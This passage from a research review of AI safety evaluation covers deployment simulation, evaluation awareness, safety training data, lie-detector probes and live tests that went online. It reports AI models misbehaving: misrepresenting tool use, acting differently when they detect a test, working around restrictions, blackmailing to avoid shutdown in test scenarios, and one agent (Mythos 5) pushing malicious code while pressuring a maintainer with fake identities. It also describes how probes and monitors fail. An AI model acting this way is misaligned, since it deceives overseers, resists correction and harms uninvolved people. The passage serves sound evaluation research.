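| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
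| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

The real rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast.

Williams and colleagues preregistered a prediction that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change, which reuses the previous model's real rates. They scored each forecast by how surprising the real counts would be if that forecast were correct, a method that gives common behaviours more weight. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about 66% of the time (p = 0.66). Without the category for doubtful facts, the average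 would have favoured the simulation.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because some behaviours are far more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change, with a median error of about a factor of 1.5 for both.

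The simulation did better on categories whose real rate changed more. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about large changes, but this comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories chosen for having changed. Nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

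The evidence that the simulation estimates rates better than the difficult prompts is also weaker than it looks. The simulation did better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). But the researchers had revised its forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the real rates, and they corrected an error in the estimates from the difficult prompts after seeing the results. They therefore don't treat the result as confirmed. The p-value was 0.13 with the forecasts they had filed in March 2026, before the release.

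The automated search for unlisted misbehaviour was tested on only one case, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. A search of that model's simulated replies would have found it before release. But the researchers ran this check afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence of how well the search would find something rare. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones.

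### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the test system differs from the one that serves real users. To separate these, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time after its release, on prefixes from its own real conversations. Let $F$ be the original forecast, $S$ the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own prefixes, and $R$ the real rate. Then

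$$\frac{R}{F}=\frac{S}{F}\times\frac{R}{S}$$

The first factor on the right compares the same model in the same test system on two sets of prefixes, so it measures the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations. The second factor compares the test system with real use on the same kind of conversations. If old prefixes halve a rate and the test system doubles it, the two factors cancel and the forecast looks perfect.

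The test system caused the largest errors. Old prefixes alone would have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5 in any category. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the test system must have contributed a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the software in the live product, and they say they have since fixed this.

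This result supports using off-policy prefixes, at least for models as similar as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It is compatible with the finding that borrowed histories change many individual verdicts, because the decomposition compares only rates.

Part of the remaining error may come from the age of the data. In the median category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during those weeks, so users' requests may not explain all of this variation. The researchers had sampled from a long period and now think using only the most recent traffic might have worked better.

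### Tasks in which the model uses tools

A reply in a coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, which read files, run programs or contact other computers. By the time of the test, those files and computers have changed. The developer also can't let an unreleased model act on the live systems, because the model could cause the damage the developer is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model write the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. The simulating model could see four kinds of material:

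- the original record, so that an identical tool call could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of responses to past tool calls
- read-only access to network services

To check how realistic the simulated runs were, they showed GPT-5.4 a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. With none of this material, the simulated run passed as real 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the simulated run passed 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. When they reran GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

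The original record helps less when the new model acts very differently from the old one, so the simulated responses may be least reliable where the developer most needs them. A result near 50% shows only that one judge couldn't tell the runs apart. The researchers had improved the judge's instructions along with the simulator's, which makes the test harder to pass, but a newer model might still detect a difference that this judge missed.

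OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed the same 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for severe misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The difference is too large to be chance. The monitor also flagged less severe misbehaviour in 13.6% of Astra's tasks, compared with 19.5% of Sol's, although Astra searched for login credentials more often.

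Since both models had the same tasks and simulator, many of the simulator's faults would affect both and partly cancel out. The comparison is therefore probably more reliable than either rate alone. When a judge compared Astra's simulated runs with the original ones, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, somewhat below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Whether the model can tell it is a test

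A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. According to OpenAI, this has already affected the results of some alignment tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by a researcher who had studied OpenAI's o3 model, reports that some alignment training made evaluation awareness at least twice as common.

Real conversations contain fewer signs of a test than invented ones, so deployment simulation should make a model less likely to suspect that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each record came from a test. They checked how often the model wrote, in its reasoning before the answer, that someone was testing its alignment. They also looked for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how others will grade or oversee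 the model.

| Source of the conversation | Separate copy calls it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (school mathematics competition) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

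The first column exaggerates the difference, because the copy relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions, and recognising a competition problem doesn't mean a model will behave differently when solving it. The other two columns are closer to the real concern, and in those too, the simulated conversations resemble real traffic far more than the alignment tests do.

However, this experiment gave GPT-5.2 prefixes from its own conversations, so it didn't test whether a new model would notice that another model had written the earlier replies. In the coding simulation, where the old replies came from various models, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in the reasoning of 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original runs. The other models' replies, the simulated tools or a greater tendency in Astra to mention tests could each explain the increase.

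Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol when tasks in which either model showed awareness of being tested were left out. This doesn't rule out awareness that the model never put into words. Astra showed awareness much more often in invented scenarios run by Apollo Research, an outside testing group. At the two highest reasoning settings, its reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% and 51% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

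In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially improved or worsened its results, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The largest gaps were in models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. A developer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that test results are always too favourable.

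### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside testers can't see a company's private traffic. Williams and colleagues tried using WildChat instead, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had agreed to the release of their chats. The researchers had three newer models each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

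On average, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a modest result, but the prefixes were two to three years old and came from much weaker models.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the analysis to five models. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often when continuing old WildChat conversations as it did in real traffic, even though all the earlier replies in those conversations came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which didn't have this fault.

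In six categories that the researchers link to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, the errors in predictions based on WildChat were about 37 times larger than in the others. A few extreme misses probably account for much of this gap, since the average error over all the misconduct categories was only a factor of 3.6. WildChat also contains little that resembles an agent's work. In about two thirds of the sampled conversations, the user wrote at most two messages, and 3% of the conversations contained only a greeting.

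Outside testers usually can't read a model's reasoning either. When the grader couldn't see it, the average error in the misconduct categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, because a confident answer may look the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Researchers can also use public data to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll tested 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, a tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misconduct, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary conversations carry information about serious risks or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults.

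### Larger changes and longer tasks

The 2.5-times limit on the error from old prefixes comes from one pair of closely related models. It can't serve as a guarantee for the next release, because calculating it requires the new model's own traffic. Williams and colleagues also warn against applying their results when a new model's abilities differ sharply from the old one's. For example, if a new model can book travel and the old one couldn't, the old conversations will contain few requests to book travel.

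Simulating only the next reply may also miss problems that develop over several turns. In early experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. That is reassuring for ordinary chats like those in the main study, but the result may not hold for an agent that works alone for hours or days.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem with an internal model built for very long tasks. Staff with limited access saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed, and the company then paused access. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into a restriction, but the new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way around it.

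Records of the earlier models would therefore contain little about what happens after that point. A single turn can include many tool calls, so a simulation could let the new model continue. However, the original record would no longer help predict the tools' responses. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. A test would need tasks long enough for that to happen, and OpenAI now says tests should match real use in length as well as content.

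## Can a fixed safety set train a model or a detector?

When a safety test reveals failures, the developer will usually want to train the model to avoid them. The test set is the most convenient material because it already contains situations that the model handles badly, and it may include safe answers. Training on it can help, but afterwards the model's score on the same items no longer shows how it behaves elsewhere.

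### Why one set can't both train and test

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests, and the developer trains it on 1,000 such requests until it refuses them all. The developer can't tell from this perfect score whether the model has improved on other harmful requests. Its failure rate on those may have dropped to 1% if it learned what makes the requests harmful, but is still 10% if it only learned to recognise these 1,000.

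Training on a benchmark can greatly inflate a model's score on it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One was trained on 15,000 ordinary examples, and the other on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies each of six complete benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. On those benchmarks, the first version averaged 42.5% and the contaminated version averaged 53.3%. The contaminated version also beat a model trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples on two of the six.

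*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the usual training measurements can't reveal this, because the training error falls and the benchmark score rises just as they would after a real improvement. A developer needs outside evidence, such as the model's scores on unpublished variants of the test items or on questions written after the training data was collected.

Anthropic ran into the same problem in safety training. Its tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where, for example, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well. They also tried a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice.

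| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with Claude's ordinary good answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that reason about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on scenarios similar to the test lowered the model's test score but didn't reduce misalignment in a separate automated audit. Training on the advice data matched the best test score with far fewer tokens and did better in the audit. The low test score after training on the advice data is also better evidence of alignment, because the model hadn't been trained on anything resembling the test.

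The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on the similar scenarios. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The two models also differ in other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are stronger evidence.

### What a held-out split repairs

The standard remedy is to divide the set before training and keep one part for testing. If the developer trains on 800 of the 1,000 requests and the model only memorises them, it will still fail on about 20 of the other 200. Testing on the held-out part therefore reveals memorisation, provided the two parts are really separate.

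When a safety set is split at random, the held-out items often aren't independent of the training items, because many items share a template. Most held-out requests then have close variants in the training set, and a model can pass by recognising the template. Keeping all items that share a template on the same side of the split fixes this.

Repeated use also makes the held-out part less reliable as a test. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, all with a true failure rate of 5%, tests each on the same 200 held-out requests and picks the one with the fewest failures. If the results are independent, the chosen version will show a failure rate of about 2.4% on average, although it is no better than the others. The developer would need to test it on new requests to estimate its failure rate fairly.

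No way of dividing the set can add situations that it lacks, such as the later turns of a conversation.

### Training on recorded safe answers

Recorded refusals can make a model safer. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B, a small, older model, on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with different numbers of recorded safe answers. They scored its replies to harmful prompts from another dataset on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4. The average was 2.37 with no safety examples, 0.95 with 250 random ones and 0.57 with 1,000. Replacing the 250 random examples with 250 clear refusals, spread evenly over the kinds of harm, lowered the average from 0.95 to 0.80. With too many safety examples, the model began to refuse harmless requests.

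Training on recorded answers can also make a model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), student models trained on a teacher's recorded safe responses became easier to jailbreak. The paper attributes this to borderline examples, weaknesses of the teacher that the students amplified, and forgetting. Removing the borderline examples reduced the damage, and two models ended up safer than before, so at least part of the problem came from the content of the answers.

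There is also reason to expect that a model's own text matters for safety. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's token probabilities with and without a safety instruction on 500 harmful requests. The differences were largest in the first ten tokens and faded after about thirty. They were especially large for openings such as "Sure" and "Here". A student model that only copies recorded refusals is never trained to recover after it has written "Sure" itself.

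Fu and colleagues then trained five models to be safer, using a frozen copy of each model, given a safety instruction, as its teacher. On-policy training gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than training on safe answers the model had written beforehand. The source of the text may explain only part of the gain, because the on-policy student also learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, while the off-policy student learned only from the tokens in the recorded answers.

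### The October 2026 comparison

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, came closer to a fair comparison, because both versions used the teacher's probabilities. Their teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, was trained from the start on text rewritten for safety. The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model of the same size. The teacher wrote the training text in the off-policy version, and the student wrote it in the on-policy version.

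All the models also received the same standard safety training. The researchers then trained each one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because even harmless further training can make a model less safe. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, averaged over four test sets. They measured general ability as average accuracy on four other tests.

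| Model | Attack success before mathematics training | After | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, the teacher's own family | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| Student, standard safety training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| Student, off-policy distillation | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| Student, on-policy distillation | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |
| Student, on-policy distillation from an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |

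Before the mathematics training, a tester would have found the off-policy and on-policy students almost equally safe. Afterwards, the off-policy student was three times as easy to attack, and slightly worse than the baseline that had received no distillation.

The deficit against the baseline is too small to show that off-policy distillation did harm. It comes largely from one test set, TDC, on which the off-policy student scored 26% and the baseline 20%. All the TDC scores are multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 prompts, so the difference may be only three answers. Without TDC, the averages are 12.0% for the off-policy student and 12.2% for the baseline. The comparison does show that off-policy distillation brought no lasting benefit, while the on-policy student did better on all four sets.

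The two versions also measured mismatch differently. The on-policy version penalised the student for assigning high probability to tokens that the teacher gave low probability, whereas the off-policy version penalised it for assigning low probability to tokens that the teacher gave high probability. The on-policy penalty may just be better at suppressing harmful words. Running both versions with the same penalty would show how much of the advantage comes from using the student's own text.

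Distillation from an ordinary teacher left the student no more robust than the baseline, so on-policy text wasn't enough by itself. On-policy distillation from SafeLM also helped two larger Llama models, though less. Their attack success rates after the mathematics training were 11.6% and 11.9%, compared with 18.7% and 16.7% with standard safety training alone. For the small student, the advantage disappeared when at least 20% of the later training data was harmful. SafeLM was the only safety-pretrained teacher in these tests.

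### Prompts that change with the model

Distillation can generate new answers while still using a fixed list of prompts. In self-play training, by contrast, one model alternates between writing difficult requests and answering them, while a separate classifier judges the results. As the model gets better at answering, it has to find new kinds of request, so the prompts continue to target its current weaknesses.

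*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared self-play with training on fixed prompts. The fixed-prompt model quickly reached nearly perfect scores in training but generalised less well to other safety tests. For the 14-billion-parameter model, self-play helped mostly on disguised requests, and the two methods did about equally well on plain ones.

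Self-play still uses fixed data, because each request starts from a list of 26,000 seed prompts. The researchers prove that if neither role could improve, the judge would rate the model's answer to every possible prompt as safe. They acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach that point, and any blind spot in the judge would remain.

### When someone else's mistakes teach more

In August 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li reported an experiment in which off-policy data generalised better. They were studying a way to train models to admit to false statements, using short dialogues in which the assistant answers a factual question, the user asks whether it lied, and the assistant replies truthfully. The first answer is false in about half of the dialogues.

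A serious side effect of the method is that a model trained on false answers starts giving more of them. Chaurasia and colleagues hoped to avoid this by using mistakes the model already makes. They asked GPT-4.1 each question ten times and kept the questions it got right between 40% and 80% of the time. They then trained one version on wrong answers GPT-4.1 had given, and another on wrong answers it had never given to the same questions.

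Everything else matched, including the wording of the dialogues and the training settings. Each version had 1,188 examples from 594 questions for multiple choice, and 976 examples from 488 questions for free-form answers.

Using the model's own mistakes did protect its accuracy. On new factual questions that GPT-4.1 had originally answered correctly, the off-policy version was wrong 48% of the time and the on-policy version 11%. (The report gives the untrained model's error rate as about zero in one place and 9% in another, so it is unclear whether on-policy training had any cost.)

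But the off-policy version was much more honest in new situations. In one test, the researchers presented each model with a right or wrong answer as if the model had written it, told it to defend the answer and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answer was truthful. The off-policy version said it was untruthful 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the on-policy version, the difference was 5 points, about the same as for the untrained model. The gap was larger when the model acted as a tutor with a hidden goal, such as obtaining the user's email address, and was then asked whether it had a hidden goal.

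One possible reason is that the model believes its own mistakes, so training it to call them lies teaches it nothing about lying. To test this, the researchers compared mistakes that GPT-4.1 made about 13% of the time with ones it made about 65% of the time. Both sets led to equally poor generalisation. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the model never gave the off-policy answers at all, and answers it never gives may be a special case.

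Both versions rejected other wrong answers 89% of the time, so the on-policy version doesn't seem to have learned to disown only its own answers. Chaurasia and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model learns to report what it believes, and that this generalises. Training on false answers the model would never give may also change it more, as the loss of accuracy suggests, and this larger change may carry over to more situations. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it used one model and mostly one random seed.

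A difference in how the two methods treat the model's own text helps reconcile this result with the distillation experiments. In on-policy distillation, a teacher corrects each token the student writes, whereas the honesty training keeps the model's own wrong answer in the dialogue as text to reproduce, followed by a confession. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude's ordinary good answers were less effective training data than answers it wrote with extra instructions about ethics. The researchers removed those instructions before training. A developer therefore can't choose training data only by which policy produced it.

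### Detectors trained on other people's text

A detector is a classifier that reads a model's output or internal activity and flags behaviour such as lying. One common kind, a probe, looks for a pattern in the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. To train a probe, researchers often have the model read lies that people or other models wrote. The probe may then learn how the model represents a lie it is reading, which could differ from how it represents a lie it is telling.

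Early results were encouraging. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) introduced a detector that classifies a model's answers to unrelated questions asked after a suspected lie. The detector was trained only on answers from GPT-3.5 when it was instructed to lie, but it also worked on other models and other kinds of lies.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, separated the effect of who wrote the text from that of a change of dataset. They trained probes on DolusChat, a collection of conversations with paired truthful and deceptive replies by humans or other companies' models. For the on-policy version, they had Llama write its own truthful and deceptive replies to the same prompts, which worked for about 90% of them. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the rates of false alarms on truthful replies compared as follows:

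| Who wrote the replies used for training | Who wrote the replies the probe then checked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Others | Others | Lowest |
| Others | Llama | Highest |
| Llama | Others | Nearly as high |
| Llama | Llama | Low, unless the probe had to catch more than 90% of lies |

The probes did best when their training and test replies came from the same source. A developer who trains and tests a probe on recorded lies would therefore get a misleadingly good result. At settings meant to catch most lies, a probe trained on other writers' text flagged more than half of the truthful replies from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

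Changing the dataset caused similar problems even when neither Llama nor Qwen had written either dataset. Except in the smallest models, probes trained and tested on DolusChat flagged less than 3% of truthful replies while catching 90% of lies. Probes trained on MASK, a dataset of 1,000 examples about facts and conspiracy theories, transferred fairly well to DolusChat for Llama, but for Qwen they flagged more than 30% of truthful replies. The difference in subject matter may not be the only cause, because the two datasets also differ in format and size.

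When lies are rare, false alarms can far outnumber the lies a detector catches. If 100 of 100,000 replies are lies, a detector that flags 90% of the lies and 30% of the honest replies will catch 90 lies and raise about 30,000 false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 3% would still produce about 3,000.

The usual summary score, AUROC, can hide this. It is the chance that a detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest reply, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran GLM-4.7-Flash on records of tasks that Gemini had carried out, and used a probe on GLM's activations to detect falsified results. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but when it was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 57% of the records with falsification, and at 1% it caught only 19%.

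### Does training on a model's own lies help?

If detectors fail because they learn from other models' lies, training them on the model's own lies should help. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026). They asked open models questions neutrally, then again under pressure, and looked for answers that contradicted the model's earlier ones. This produced about 200,000 labelled examples across 12 settings and eight model families. They then trained Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied.

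The detectors' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie included in training, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on kinds left out, barely better than asking an untrained model. A random held-out split would have made the detectors look nearly finished. Training on more kinds of lie didn't help with new ones. The detectors seemed to learn surface features, since training on one false claim of inability helped them detect another, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

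The labels were also a problem. A stricter check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them, often because an apparent lie might have been an ordinary change of answer. A model may also be unable to report why it gave an answer, and then no amount of training on such examples would teach it to. The experiment shows that training a detector on a model's own lies isn't enough, but without a matched detector trained on other models' lies, it can't show how much the source matters.

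These models lied because a prompt pressured them, but the lies that most worry safety researchers would come from training. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested this difference by building 13 models with hidden beliefs or behaviours. One believed its user was a woman and used feminine endings when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Its written reasoning confirmed that it held this belief.

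The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors that read activations or token probabilities scored 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that the original models told under instructions, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained-in lies. A model told to lie and a model trained to lie are different policies, even if their replies are identical. A judge that read the model's reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained-in lies, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

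A developer who finds a few real cases of misbehaviour can still use them to train a detector. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty from as few as one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of normal examples raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05, compared with using equal numbers of positive and normal examples.

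In the spam task, another language model also wrote variations on the real cases. Adding a modest number of these helped about as much as doubling the number of real cases. With ten or twenty times as many, performance fell, apparently because the probes were detecting the writing style of the model that wrote the variations.

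## How can testers gather evidence that fits the model to be deployed?

The most direct way to get on-policy evidence is to let the new model act in the real world and record what happens. The model then reaches states through its own actions, and real people and websites respond to it, but its mistakes also have real consequences. In 2026, several tests with internet access affected uninvolved people and companies, and testers have since restricted such access. They can instead run a few well-chosen trials, simulate the people and tools, or release the model gradually.

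### Live tests that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with open internet access to download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to its model Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total. In the worst of the nine, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

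Even this live test didn't run the model as customers use it. AISI had switched off the filters that block misuse for hacking, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. Nine in 43 is therefore the rate for an unfiltered model in an unusual situation. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

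Other tests went online by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. Fortune (2026) reported that in one of these cases, 15 real systems installed a software package during the hour or so that it was online, and Claude obtained and used a security company's credentials. A fictional target can also cause problems if it shares its name with a real web domain, as happened in an exercise described in *Addressing Recent Incidents* by Irregular, a company that builds such tests.

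Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds milder cases from October. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

Testers were slow to notice some of these events. AISI's agents began acting outside the exercise on 25 July, and its security team noticed three days later from unusual network traffic. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January. It later scanned about 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, but found no further cases of similar severity.

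AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident. Before resuming most of its testing, it tightened internet controls, introduced monitoring during each run and changed how it designs tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). These restrictions make live on-policy data scarcer, so testers have to learn more from each trial.

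### A few trials where the records are thin

If a tester can afford only a few trials, the best use for them may be to fill gaps in the old records. Li and colleagues, who call such gaps audit blind spots, developed a method for choosing these trials, called CAD. It starts from a measure of how badly the data matches the target policy:

$$\Psi(q)=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)}$$

Here $d_\pi(s,a)$ is the target policy's occupancy of the pair $(s,a)$, and $q(s,a)$ is that pair's share of the data. If the two match everywhere, $\Psi$ is 1. If the target policy visits a pair that the data can never contain, $\Psi$ is infinite. Marginalised importance sampling weights each recorded step by the ratio of occupancies. Its expected squared error is at most a constant times $\Psi/n$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories, provided the estimates of both occupancies are reasonably accurate.

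In the online shop, the new model acts at once in 80% of conversations and the old one in 10%, so 10,000 old conversations give $\Psi=6.44$. Suppose the developer adds 1,111 trials in which the model always acts at once. The combined data then has 2,111 cases of acting at once and 9,000 of asking first, or 19% and 81%:

$$\Psi=\frac{0.8^2}{0.19}+\frac{0.2^2}{0.81}=3.42$$

The table compares this with other ways of collecting the same number of new conversations. The standard error is for the new model's estimated error rate, in percentage points.

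| Data | $\Psi$ | $\Psi/n$, in units of 1/10,000 | Standard error | Errors in the new conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 old conversations | 6.44 | 6.4 | 0.56 | – |
| The same, plus 1,111 more with the old model | 6.44 | 5.8 | 0.54 | 16 |
| 1,111 trials of the new model, without the old data | 1 | 9.0 | 0.60 | 47 |
| Old data plus 1,111 trials of the new model | 3.81 | 3.4 | 0.41 | 47 |
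| Old data plus 1,111 trials that always act at once | 3.42 | 3.1 | 0.38 | 56 |

More data from the old model barely helps. Trials run with the new model match its behavior perfectly, but there are too few to use alone. Adding either these trials or the targeted ones to the old data helps a lot, and the targeted trials are only slightly better. They also cause more errors because they are designed to concentrate on the riskier action. A shop that ran targeted trials with real customers would need staff ready to undo the mistakes.

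Targeted trials matter most when the old data has no relevant cases. If the old model had always asked first, $\Psi$ would be infinite no matter how many conversations the shop recorded. Adding 1,111 trials of acting immediately would reduce $\Psi$ to 6.44.

With more than one decision, a tester can't place the trials freely. To see how the model treats a customer whose order it has just cancelled by mistake, somebody first has to get it into that situation, and acting at once does so only 5% of the time. The 1,111 trials would produce about 56 such cases. CAD therefore considers only patterns of visits $x$ that some policy could actually produce:

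$$\sum_a x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,d_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}x(s',a')\,P(s\mid s',a')$$

The time spent in a state must equal the contribution from trajectories that start there, which happens with probability $d_0(s)$, plus the arrivals from other states, where $P$ gives the probability of each move. Among the patterns of visits that satisfy this condition, CAD finds the one that lowers $\Psi$ the most when combined with the existing data. It then computes the policy that would produce that pattern.

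The calculation depends on which states the target policy would visit, which the old data doesn't show. CAD therefore works in rounds, three in the experiments. In each round, it uses all the data so far to estimate how actions lead to new states, forecasts the target policy's visits, and chooses the next batch of trials. If the data contains no results for an action, CAD initially treats every next state as equally likely.

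Li and colleagues tested CAD on a small grid maze, on a simulated moon landing and on driving. The maze's old policy mostly wandered on the wrong side of a wall, while the target policy walked around it to the goal. For the driving test, the logs followed human drivers in recordings from Waymo, a self-driving car company, and the target policy was a trained driving system. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of the estimated value:

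| Task | Recorded runs | New trials | Logs only | With trials of the target policy | With CAD's trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze (true value 3.0) | 100 | 5 | 2.97 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Maze | 100 | 50 | 2.97 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Moon landing (true value about 14) | 1,000 | 10 | 11.0 | 10.6 | 8.0 |
| Moon landing | 1,000 | 200 | 11.0 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Driving, errors × 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 3.82 | 2.34 | 1.13 |
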